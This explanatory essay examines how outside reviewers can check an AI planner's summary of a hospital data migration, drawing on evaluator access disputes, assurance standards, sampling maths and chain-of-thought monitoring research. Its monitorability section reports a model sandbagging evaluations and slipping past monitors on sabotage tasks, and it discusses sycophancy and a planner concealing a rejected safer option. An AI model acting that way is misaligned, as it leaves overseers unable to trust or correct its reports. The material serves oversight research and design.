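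Contact with employees is the most obvious gap. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that staff help outsiders find their blind spots. She says that only two of the assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter an engineer with an awkward concern from getting in touch.

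Even when a conversation with employees is approved, the reviewer can't freely publish what it learns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms at length. They bar Apollo from publishing information from employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them, which the terms call an attestation. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but it also gives OpenAI, the author in this case, a say over the kind of evidence that outsiders find hardest to get any other way.

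According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo can do little to enforce this, because a document can be both embarrassing and confidential, and an outsider who hasn't seen it can't tell why OpenAI withheld it.

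Critics, including Tomek Korbak, called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation and was one of three safety employees the company then fired. He may have a grievance, but he also knows how the earlier review worked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. thezvi considers the four projects worthwhile but the promise unmet, and adds that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

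He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up a great deal of money to stay separate. Even so, a company reviewing a possible buyer has interests besides the accuracy of its findings.

By December, Apollo's project was showing signs of trouble. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. The EconoTimes article is one brief report from a minor outlet, so it needs confirmation. Under a similar restriction, the reviewer of the hospital plan might have been able to examine how the planner schedules database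 copies but not how it chooses between routes.

### Protecting the reviewer's independence

The easiest protection is for the reviewer to record a fuller first opinion. After reading only the plan's text, it writes down its main worries and questions along with its estimate, and sends them to the director before it questions the planner or sees the planner's summary. If the first opinion mentions the clinics and the final report doesn't, the director can ask what changed. An AI reviewer can follow this order more strictly than a person. One session can write the first opinion without access to the planner, and a new session with access can write the second, so the director gets one opinion that the planner could not have influenced.

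This should help keep the reviewer's errors separate from the planner's, but how much it would help with AI plans is unknown. A person may also cling to a first opinion even when access to the planner should have corrected it. If the reviewer guessed that the wards would lose their records for seven hours, it might resist the planner's better-founded estimate of four. The order of reading also doesn't help if the author picked a sympathetic reviewer.

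Fixed rights of access would reduce the bargaining. During the pilot, Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors. At AAL-3, they would also give auditors authority to examine any area of concern. A reviewer who has such rights from the start has less reason to please the company in order to get documents.

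A list of rights can also be too rigid. The Hugging Face investigators learned that their transcripts were incomplete only by working with them, and a contract for two days and one set of files would have stopped them at that point. The hospital group could avoid this by giving the reviewer the access needed to establish why the planner chose the single weekend. The reviewer would get the planning transcript, the files the planner used and enough reruns to answer that question, and could ask for more.

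No law makes AI companies accept such terms. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them, according to NPR, and Kokotajlo argues that only legal mandates would change the balance of power. The White House accord that six companies signed in September includes independent evaluation, but Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Unlike the public, a hospital group can make access a condition of buying the planner. It can also choose and pay the reviewer itself.

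Separate funding removes the most obvious stake. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was also unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide. So an unpaid reviewer may still depend on the author for access and negotiate with it over wording. If the hospital group pays, the reviewer depends on the group instead. That is better for the director, unless the managers who hire the reviewer also chose the planner.

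Brundage and colleagues would add mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors. These rules would shrink an already small pool of experts. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. Li's findings on grant committees suggest that the knowledge lost by excluding everyone with a connection could outweigh the gain in impartiality, although the connected reviewers she studied were not being paid by the applicants.

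Reviewers can also publish what they asked for and didn't get. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for permission to explain the limits of Apollo's work, and describes it as essential to the pilot. A reviewer can go further and decline to give an opinion. Apollo's *Scheming research*, a list of its past assessments, records that it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

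A list of refusals would be useful to the operations director even without the motives behind them. If the reviewer asked for the planning transcript and did not receive it, the director would know that only the planner's word supports the summary's claim that the planner chose the safest practical option. The director could then delay approval until the transcript arrives. Publishing refusals also gives a developer that wants to look open a reason not to refuse. That reason disappears if the developer can withdraw without anyone knowing, as companies could in METR's pilot, so the reviewer has to keep the right to publish the list even after a withdrawal.

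The director will usually need more detail than the public. Under Transluce's agreement, the Safety and Security Committee receives the complete findings, while OpenAI can request redactions in the public version. The hospital group could divide access the same way. The director would read everything under a confidentiality agreement, and patients' representatives would read a version without server names. Much of the dispute over publication would then have no bearing on the approval.

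A list of the developer's refusals can include only what the reviewer knew to request. If the reviewer didn't realize that the planner might have compared two routes, it wouldn't have asked for the comparison, so the comparison wouldn't be on the list.

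## Requiring the author to hand over its working materials

The hospital group can keep a standing list of what the planner must hand over with every plan, so that the reviewer doesn't have to know what to request. If the list includes every option the planner rejected, the reviewer should receive the comparison with the staged move.

### The list for the hospital plan

Five items would cover most of what the planner recorded about its choices.

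| Material | What it might contain for the hospital plan | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The passage in which the planner weighs one weekend against a staged move | The planner writes it and the software saves it |
| Rejected options, with reasons | "One hospital at a time: safer, but three weeks longer" | The planner |
| Assumptions, with sources | "The largest database copies in six hours", with a link to the rehearsal that measured it | The planner writes the assumption, but the source should come from elsewhere |
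| Contingencies, with triggers | "If record counts still differ at 02:00 on Sunday, go back to the old data centre" | The planner |
| Execution log of the planning session | Every file opened, search run and message sent, with times | The software |

The planner writes all of the materials except the log, so a reviewer can use the log to check the rest. For example, the reviewer can see whether the planner opened the sources it cites for its assumptions.

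Contingencies need triggers because "if the copy fails" leaves a tired engineer to decide what counts as failure. A good trigger specifies something a person can observe, a time, and who decides. The reviewer can then check whether it comes early enough. If going back to the old data centre takes ten hours and the clinics open at 08:00 on Monday, a trigger at 04:00 on Monday is six hours too late.

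The planner may not list an assumption it never noticed making, such as that the wards can manage without records. The group can check for this by requiring the planner to state, for every outage in the plan, who loses access, for how long, and who agreed to it. If the planner names no one who agreed, the reviewer would know to ask the clinics.

The group should also find out before planning starts whether its software keeps a full reasoning trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning text in only 670 of their 5,851 coding sessions. The median length of that text was 40 characters, which suggests the software had saved short summaries rather than the original text.

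Earlier drafts of the plan are worth keeping too. In 535 of those sessions, the agent wrote both a task list and a prose plan, and the two matched poorly, with an average F1 of 0.275. Agents typically wrote the task list early, in terms close to the user's request, and the prose plan later, after reading the code. If the hospital's planner worked the same way, its first outline might still contain the staged move.

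### Why silence can count as bad news

In theory, an author will disclose even unflattering material if readers are suspicious enough. Grossman and Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, and economists call the result *unravelling*. Suppose the planner has scored how safe its chosen route is compared with the best alternative, from 0 (much worse) to 100 (much better), and every score is equally likely. It can show the director the score or withhold it, but can't fake it. Its goal is for the director to think well of the plan.

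1. If the director assumes that a planner who shows nothing has an average score of 50, every planner with a score above 50 does better by showing it.
2. The director realizes this and concludes that a silent planner's score must be below 50, or 25 on average. Now every planner above 25 does better by showing its score.
3. The director lowers the estimate again, to 12.5, and more planners disclose. This continues until only a planner with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

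The argument depends on the director knowing that the score exists. Dye showed in 1985 that if some authors have nothing to disclose, and readers can't tell which ones, others can withhold what they have and pass as having nothing.

Let *u* be the share of planners that never compared the routes, and put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A planner with a score below some threshold *t* stays silent. At the threshold, showing the score and staying silent leave the director with the same opinion, so *t* must equal the average score that the director expects from a silent planner. The silent group consists of the planners with no comparison, whose plans would average 0.5, and those hiding a score below *t*, which average *t*/2:

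$$t = \frac{u \times \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-u)\,t \times \tfrac{t}{2}}{u + (1-u)\,t}, \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{\sqrt{u}}{1+\sqrt{u}}$$

If a quarter of planners never made a comparison, *t* is one-third. Planners that made one and scored in the lowest third stay silent, so half of all silent planners are hiding a comparison. Even if only 1% of planners never made one, *t* is about 0.09, so roughly one in eleven of the planners that made a comparison can safely hide it.

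The hospital group can remove this excuse by requiring the planner to compare alternatives and hand over the comparison. A planner that then says "I did not compare any alternatives" is admitting that it broke its instructions. The log can also show that the claim is false, for instance if the planner calculated how long a staged move would take.

A planner could still satisfy the rule by listing an absurd alternative, such as moving everything on a Monday morning, and leaving out the staged move. The director could not tell from the list that a better option was missing, so the reviewer would have to search the trace and the log for omitted options.

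Both arguments also assume that the director treats a blank entry as a warning. If the director reads it as "nothing to report", the planner has no reason to fill it in. Rocchia's results also support asking a specific question, such as "What was the safest route you considered, and why did you reject it?", over using a general heading like "other options".

### Claims that come with a proof

For some claims, the planner can hand over conclusive evidence, so the reviewer doesn't need to trust the planner. Computer scientists call a program a *certifying algorithm* if it produces a *witness* with each answer that makes the answer easy to check.

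Suppose the group wants to move its largest systems over two nights, but some pairs can't move on the same night because they need the same engineers. The planner has to report whether this is possible. If it is, a timetable proves it, and the reviewer only has to check that no conflicting pair shares a night.

If no two-night timetable is possible, the planner might point to the pharmacy, laboratory and radiology systems, each of which conflicts with the other two. Two of the three would have to share a night, so no timetable can work. The reviewer can confirm this in a minute without repeating the planner's search. Evidence of this kind always exists when no timetable works, because some odd number of systems will form a loop in which each conflicts with the next. The systems around the loop would have to alternate between the two nights, which is impossible with an odd number.

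The planner can similarly support the claim that "the move can't take less than 31 hours" by listing steps that must be done in order and take 31 hours in total. The reviewer adds up the durations and checks that each step depends on the one before it.

These proofs are only as reliable as the facts they start from. The hospital may have since hired a second pharmacy engineer, or a copy that took six hours in rehearsal may take nine on the night. Most of what the director wants to know also depends on facts that no calculation can establish, such as whether the wards will cope for four hours or whether three weeks was the real reason for rejecting the staged move. For such claims, the planner can at most supply a source that someone else can check, such as a dated message from a ward manager. There is also no witness for the claim that the plan leaves out nothing important, because the reviewer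 would need a complete list of what matters in a hospital to check it.

### What the reasoning trace adds

For claims about the planner's reasons, the trace is usually the best evidence available. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 tests in 24 settings to measure how much traces help a monitor, a second model that tries to infer something about an agent's behaviour. In some tests, researchers changed something in the agent's surroundings and checked whether the monitor could tell why the agent's behaviour had changed. In others, the agent worked on problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor had to identify the steps it had taken. In the rest, the monitor predicted a property of the result, such as whether the agent had cheated.

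In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the agent's reasoning trace than with only its actions and final answers. They also tended to do better when the agent reasoned for longer. Most of the models were OpenAI's, and the company warns that agents may behave differently outside tests.

OpenAI also tried asking the agents follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. Monitors improved most when they saw the agent's new reasoning trace, and less when they saw only its new answer. OpenAI concludes that models are "not forthcoming in their answers to the user". The company calls these results preliminary, but they suggest that a reviewer who questions the hospital planner should ask for the reasoning trace behind each reply, since the reply alone may omit useful information.

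In one test, monitors reading the traces could detect very little *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. That weakness matters when the author has a stake in the plan. A planner that chose the single weekend because the director seemed to be in a hurry might leave no sign of that in its reasoning.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines two properties that a reviewer could check in any trace. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same result. If the planner spends pages on copying speeds and then adopts the single weekend without comparing it to anything, its trace is legible but has poor coverage. The reviewer would know that part of the reasoning was missing, but not what it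 was. The method is designed for models that aren't trying to hide anything, and the paper recommends separate tests for those that might be.

At the time, they found that several leading models scored well. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls what it writes in its trace better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which calls the drop a "substantial decrease".

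OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol overall. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary text. So nobody has shown that an Astra-based planner would conceal a rejected option from a hospital. But a trace with nothing worrying in it is less reassuring from Astra than it would have been from an older model. An explicit comparison of the two routes would be as useful as before, because the reviewer can check it against the log.

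Later models' reasoning may be even harder to monitor. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which text passes through the same layers of the model repeatedly. They feared that other companies would take the design further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Developers can also damage traces through training. The research questions in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reflect a general concern that rewarding clean traces can make them less informative.

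The hospital group can't control any of this, but it can ask its supplier which model the planner uses and how well monitors do with that model's traces. It may also be able to choose the model. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it used more computing power.

### Summaries of summaries

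The complete materials for a 400-step plan could run to thousands of pages. Someone has to condense them, and the way they do it affects how much information is lost. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured such losses in 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each game's rules fit in a 300-character note. One model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with such a note and in 0.6% without one.

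Liu then had agents work out the rules themselves. In one setup, a single agent played a game eight times and kept everything it had seen. In another, eight agents played once each, and each wrote the next a note of up to 300 characters, based on its own attempt and the note it had received. All six models learned less by passing notes than by keeping the full record. For most of them, eight agents in a row did about as well as one agent after four attempts.

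To find the cause, Liu varied what the writer of each note could see and what the next player received. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it lost the most, with scores from 0 to 5.

| What the next player has | Average score in the last four attempts |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the full record | 3.47 |
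| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every earlier attempt | 4.24 |

Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for this model. It recovered 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, so a good record doesn't make up for a poor summarizer. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered about 60% of a much smaller loss.

The last two rows of the table support using an outside reviewer. In these games, an agent that had not played before could read a complete record of what appeared on the screen and what the agents did, without their reasoning, and do as well as one that had played every round. However, the newcomer was the same model, and its job was to play the game, not to explain anyone's choices. A log of the hospital planning session would show that the planner calculated the length of a staged move, but perhaps not why it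 rejected that option.

Better instructions did not make up for the missing record. Liu asked writers to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57, slightly worse than with the plain request. Longer notes helped, raising its score to 3.83 at 1,500 characters, probably because they had room for raw observations. If one of its notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time, but if a note left a rule out, the next one supplied it only 14% of the time.

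A planner that works on a migration for days may fill its context window several times and continue from its own summaries. If the first summary left out the staged move, later ones probably won't restore it. Liu therefore recommends storing the full record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The hospital group could do the same for the person or system that writes the director's summary.

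The games were artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that real work would show losses of the same size. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in games that it could solve within two attempts. The length of the staged move is a single figure that fits easily in one note. The greater danger is losing a pattern that only emerges from several sessions, such as one hospital's copies always running slow on days when its laboratory sends results.

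Software can also narrow down a log without summarizing it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched 355,942 logged actions for commands that can't be undone, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and found 1,148, or 0.3%. A similar search of the 400 steps could give the reviewer a short list of original entries to read.

### A budget forecast without the Treasury's figures

British governments have for years had to hand over working materials to an outside forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), and a recent failure shows how such a duty can fall short. The OBR produces the official forecasts of the public finances. To forecast departmental spending, it starts from limits the Treasury sets and judges how closely departments will keep to them. The Treasury is the author here, and the OBR is the outside reviewer.

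By law, the OBR has a right to all the government information it reasonably requires. Its agreement with the Treasury also makes Treasury officials responsible for alerting the OBR to problems. Yet the OBR's *Review of the March 2024 forecast for departmental expenditure limits* (2024) found that the Treasury had not told it about large pressures on that year's budgets.

Treasury and OBR officials met on 8 February 2024 to discuss the forecast. Departments usually spend slightly less than their limits, and the Treasury advised the OBR to keep assuming that they would underspend by £2.9 billion. The Treasury itself estimated at the time that departments faced £23.8 billion of extra costs. It had a reserve of £12.7 billion and expected £4.6 billion of the costs to fall away, which left £6.5 billion unfunded. The gap was £9.5 billion when measured against a forecast that assumed an underspend.

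The gap grew to £16.3 billion by the budget on 6 March and £21.9 billion by July, according to HM Treasury's *Government response to the OBR review of the March 2024 forecast* (2024). Between the February meeting and the budget, the Treasury also moved £3.5 billion out of the reserve, again without discussing it with the OBR.

HM Treasury's reasons for this are that the financial year hadn't started, departments hadn't finished their planning, the estimates were uncertain, and the meeting by convention looked mainly at the current year. Its position was that departments should absorb the extra costs, so it gave the OBR figures that assumed they would. The OBR points out that the government had not identified or announced any measures to make this happen. On the hospital list, "departments will find the savings" would appear as an assumption without a source.

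The OBR could have asked more questions, but it had little reason to be suspicious. In the nine years before the pandemic, its year-ahead forecasts of this spending had missed by an average of only £1.2 billion, or 0.3%. Partly because of that record, its discussions with the Treasury on departmental spending were less formal and detailed than on other subjects. As in Dye's argument, a reader who has good reason to think there is nothing to disclose does not find silence alarming.

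The OBR says it would have reached "a materially different judgement" if it had had the missing figures. It would very likely have dropped the assumed underspend and forecast higher spending. It can't tell how much higher, because that would have depended on the Treasury's plans for savings, which the OBR never had a chance to question.

The government accepted all ten of the review's recommendations. The Treasury must now provide a breakdown by department with the risks to each, report every quarter on claims against the reserve, and update the OBR until the forecast is published. A member of the Treasury's board must sign the written submission. The OBR also meets the departments' own finance directors, so it no longer depends on the Treasury for their account. The hospital's reviewer could also speak to the ward managers, and someone at the hospital group could sign a statement that the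 planner's materials are complete.

The rules took longer to carry out than to write. In May 2026, nineteen months after the review, a minister said in a written answer, *Budgets* (HM Treasury, 2026), that the Treasury was still working with the OBR to implement its commitments.

Later results don't show how much the missing information mattered. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) found that day-to-day departmental spending was £63.6 billion above the March 2024 forecast. Changes in how the accounts classify spending explain £41.1 billion of this and changes in policy explain £22.1 billion, which leaves £0.4 billion as a forecasting difference. But the OBR counts any increase in spending limits as a change in policy, even if the money pays for costs that the Treasury already knew about. The £22.1 billion also includes new choices by the government that took office in July. A hospital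 group could misjudge its planner in the same way if it extended the outage on the night and recorded that as a new decision, because the original forecast would then look accurate.

### Outsiders who borrow the author's bias

An outside forecaster that lacks information may also rely too heavily on the author's conclusions. In *Fiscal forecast errors*, Merola and Pérez (2013) compared governments' own deficit forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 with those of the European Commission and the OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries. Critics had often accused governments of political bias and called for independent forecasts instead. In a working version of the study, Merola and Pérez (2012) found that governments' forecasts were no worse than the international organizations', and that politics had also affected the organizations' forecasts.

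They suggest the outsiders may have picked up the bias while looking for information in the government's forecast. A government knows which measures it is planning, so its forecast contains useful hints. But the forecast may also be too optimistic for political reasons, and an outsider who sees only the final figure can't easily tell how much of it reflects knowledge and how much optimism. A summary of the study from ESRI, an Irish research institute, calls this a "signal extraction problem".

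The same thing could happen to the hospital's reviewer if the planner hands over only its conclusion that the wards will lose their records for four hours. The reviewer would probably repeat that figure, since it would have nothing better. With the rehearsal logs and the planned start time of each step, it could calculate its own figure. The group should therefore give the reviewer the logs and original sources before the planner's reasoning, which may be persuasive even where it is wrong.

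## Pairing the author's summary with an independent attestation

A reviewer with the planner's logs and sources could write the summary for the director. Alternatively, the planner, which knows its own reasons best, could write the summary, and the reviewer could check it against the same materials. The director would then get the planner's summary together with the reviewer's signed opinion of it.

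### The procedure

1. The planner writes its summary as numbered claims and ties each one to evidence.
2. The reviewer reads the plan and the working materials. Before opening the summary, it lists the facts it expects to find there.
3. The reviewer checks claims in the summary against the record.
4. It then works in the other direction, starting from the record and its own list and looking for each item in the summary.
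5. It signs an opinion that covers what it checked and how, what it asked for and didn't get, and where it disagrees with the planner.
6. The director receives the summary and the opinion as two separate texts.

Three of the hospital group's 40 claims might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence the planner cites | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Two copies of every record exist before the old system shuts down. | Steps 212, 215 and 301 | The steps are in the right order |
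| 18. The wards lose their records for four hours. | Rehearsal log and planned start times | The times add up to four hours if every copy runs at its rehearsed speed |
| 31. We chose the safest practical option. | The comparison of routes in the reasoning trace | The planner had rated the staged move safer |

Without the third citation, the reviewer might have accepted claim 31 as a matter of opinion. If the planner has no evidence for a claim, it should label the claim as its own judgement.

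The reviewer makes its list first because earlier judgements can sway later ones. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). They had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note saying that the text was a revision and giving an earlier score, which was a random number below 4. With the note, seven of the models gave lower scores on average, by up to 0.7 points. A warning to disregard the note did not reduce this shift, though it improved accuracy in a separate experiment where models sorted a company's data into categories. The models are old, and a planner's summary deserves more attention than a random number. But an AI reviewer can easily make its list in a separate session, just as it can form its first opinion of the plan in one.

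Keeping the two texts separate lets the director see who is responsible for each statement. If the planner and the reviewer negotiated a joint text, claim 31 might become "a practical option with acceptable risk", and the director would never learn that they had disagreed.

The planner should still have a chance to correct the reviewer's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions. The reviewer will also find mistakes in the summary that the planner can fix before the director reads it. The reviewer's opinion should list these, because a director deciding how far to trust the remaining claims would want to know if five others had been wrong. When Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions.

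### Attesting to a figure or working it out

Accountants have detailed rules for this kind of opinion. ISAE 3000, issued in revised form by the international auditing standards board (IAASB, 2013), covers many subjects besides past financial accounts. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' national edition, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), classifies each job in two ways.

One way to classify engagements is by who does the measuring. In an *attestation engagement*, someone else measures the matter and the reviewer gives an opinion on the result. In a *direct engagement*, the reviewer measures it. For example, if the planner calculates a four-hour outage and the reviewer judges whether that figure is fair, the reviewer is attesting. If the reviewer calculates the outage from the rehearsal timings, the engagement is direct.

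Attestations also differ in how much the reader can rely on the opinion. For *reasonable assurance*, the reviewer does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states the conclusion positively. For *limited assurance*, the reviewer does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything they found suggests a material error. An error is *material* if it could change the reader's decision.

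| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | "In our opinion, the planner's summary is a fair account of the plan in all material respects." | "In the checks listed below, we found nothing to suggest that the planner's summary is materially wrong or incomplete." |
| Direct | "In our opinion, the planned steps will leave the wards without records for four to five hours at the rehearsed speeds." | "We made a rough calculation from one rehearsal and found nothing to suggest an outage longer than five hours." |

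A busy director could easily read the limited attestation as confirmation that nothing is wrong. The standard therefore requires the reviewer to describe the checks and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a fuller engagement. It also bars the reviewer from using a symbol, such as a green tick, unless a written report is readily available with it.

Either kind of opinion depends on the *criteria*, the benchmarks for judging the summary. The standard counts an omission as a misstatement only relative to those criteria. If they require only that the summary describe the 400 steps accurately, the planner can leave out the staged move and the reviewer can still sign a clean opinion. The hospital group should therefore write the criteria itself or have the reviewer write them. They could require the summary to include every step that can't be undone, every contingency, any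 option the planner rated safer, and who agreed to each outage. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to define criteria rather than accept a company's own.

Claims about the future need careful wording. One of the standard's model opinions is that a forecast is "properly prepared", not that it will come true. Likewise, the hospital's reviewer can confirm that the four-hour figure follows from the rehearsals, but can't promise that the wards will have their records back in that time. The opinion should name the version of the plan it covers and the assumptions behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, as might happen here if a later rehearsal ran slower.

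If the problem is confined to claim 31, the reviewer can give a *qualified* opinion, that the summary is fair "except for" that claim. If errors run through the whole summary, it gives an *adverse* opinion. If it never received the reasoning trace and couldn't get the evidence another way, it can qualify its opinion, decline to give one, or withdraw. The standard also requires the reviewer to ask the other side for a written statement that they have shared all the relevant information they know of. If nobody will sign that statement, the reviewer has to reconsider how far it can trust everything else it received.

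A hospital group can borrow these rules without claiming to follow the standard. The standard assumes that the reviewer belongs to a firm with professional ethics and quality controls, and an AI reviewer does not. The standard also warns that vague phrases such as "by reference to ISAE 3000" can mislead readers.

### What ten checks can find

Suppose that 3 of the 40 claims are false and the reviewer has time to check 10, chosen at random. The first false claim escapes if it is among the 30 that the reviewer doesn't check, which has a probability of 30/40. If it escapes, the second has 29 unchecked places left out of 39, and the third then has 28 out of 38. The probability that all three escape is

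$$\frac{30}{40} \times \frac{29}{39} \times \frac{28}{38} \approx 0.41$$

So the reviewer finds at least one false claim with probability 0.59. For *n* checks, the formula is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - \frac{(40-n)(39-n)(38-n)}{40 \times 39 \times 38}$$

The probability is 0.943 with 24 checks and 0.954 with 25, so a reviewer who wants a 95% chance has to check 25 of the 40 claims.

A limited opinion based on ten checks may mean little. A reviewer could honestly report finding nothing wrong, but it would find nothing 41% of the time even if the summary contained three false claims, and about 5% of the time if it contained nine. If only one claim is false, ten checks have a 25% chance of including it, and a 95% chance takes 38 checks.

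The formula also depends on the reviewer recognizing every false claim it checks. Yang and colleagues' automatic checker caught 87% of unfaithful claims. At that rate, the chance of catching at least one of three false claims in ten checks falls from 59% to 53%. The opinion should therefore include how many claims the reviewer checked, how it chose them and, if anyone has measured it, how often its method misses an error.

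### Tracing from the record to the summary

Checking claims can never reveal an omission, even if the reviewer checks all 40. Auditors face the same problem. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, explains that an auditor can't find missing entries in an account by sampling the entries that are there. To find sales that a company never recorded, the auditor can start from the shipping documents and look for each shipment in the accounts. ACCA, an international accountancy body, lists sampling sales from the ledger instead of the original documents among the common deficiencies it finds in audits.

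For the hospital plan, the reviewer can start from the 12 contingencies and look for each in the summary. If 2 are missing and it traces 4 at random, the probability that it finds at least one is

$$1 - \frac{10}{12} \times \frac{9}{11} \times \frac{8}{10} \times \frac{7}{9} \approx 0.58$$

A 95% chance takes 9 of the 12, so the reviewer might as well trace them all.

The reviewer has to choose a source that contains whatever might be missing. The staged move is a rejected option, so the reviewer needs to trace the list of rejected options as well as the contingencies. The planner never thought of the clinics, so finding them takes a source the planner didn't produce, such as the hospital group's own list of departments. The reviewer could pick any clinic from that list and look in the summary for how long it will go without records and who there agreed to it. Since nobody asked any clinic,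 a single trace would be enough to find the gap.

AI reviewers need this structure even more than people do. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that write clinical notes from recorded consultations. The researchers made pairs of notes that were identical except for an error in one, then had AI judges score each note against the transcript. Eight versions of the judge ranked the flawed note below the intact one 79 to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. Telling the judges to look for omissions as well mostly made them flag more notes, both flawed and intact.

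The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. In one version, the model listed the facts in a separate call, without seeing the note. This version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones. Another version did everything in one call and flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both missed most of the notes with omissions. The eight weaker versions had no room to reason before answering, so better-equipped judges might do better without a list. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of other errors.

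This is another reason for the reviewer to list its expectations before it opens the summary. It can turn each expectation into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the 02:00 decision to go back to the old data centre in the summary?"

But no list can guarantee that the summary is complete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) proves a related point about lists written by language models. Even a reviewer that perfectly judges every item it thinks of can't certify that the list is complete, because it may never think of a missing item. An honest opinion on the hospital summary would therefore name the sources the reviewer traced, without claiming that nothing is missing.

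Partial omissions are harder to catch. Both of the better methods failed when Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact but left a second mention elsewhere in the note. The planner might similarly mention "a fallback to the old data centre" but leave out the deadline for using it. A reviewer that only looks for the fallback would miss the omitted deadline. For each contingency, the reviewer should check that the summary includes the trigger, the deadline and the person who decides.

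The planner can make gaps in the summary easier to see by adding a table that lists all 12 contingencies, each with the number of the matching claim or the words "not in the summary". In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models became much better at spotting deleted text when a placeholder marked each gap. The reviewer would still have to compare the table with the plan, because the planner could leave out a row.

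### Which claims to check

Random sampling treats all claims as equally important. A wrong database count may do no harm, but a wrong claim about backup copies could leave a ward without a patient's allergy record. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and sample from the rest.

Suppose that 8 of the 40 claims concern patient safety or irreversible steps, and that one of these 8 and two of the other 32 are false. The reviewer has time for 15 checks.

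| How the reviewer uses 15 checks | Chance of finding the dangerous false claim | Chance of finding at least one of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 at random | 38% | 62% |
| All 8 important claims, then 7 of the other 32 at random | 100% | 40% |

The second method catches fewer minor errors, but that is a reasonable trade-off for certainty about the dangerous one. The reviewer still needs the seven random checks, because it may be wrong about what is important. The standard also requires every item in the part the auditor samples to have some chance of being selected.

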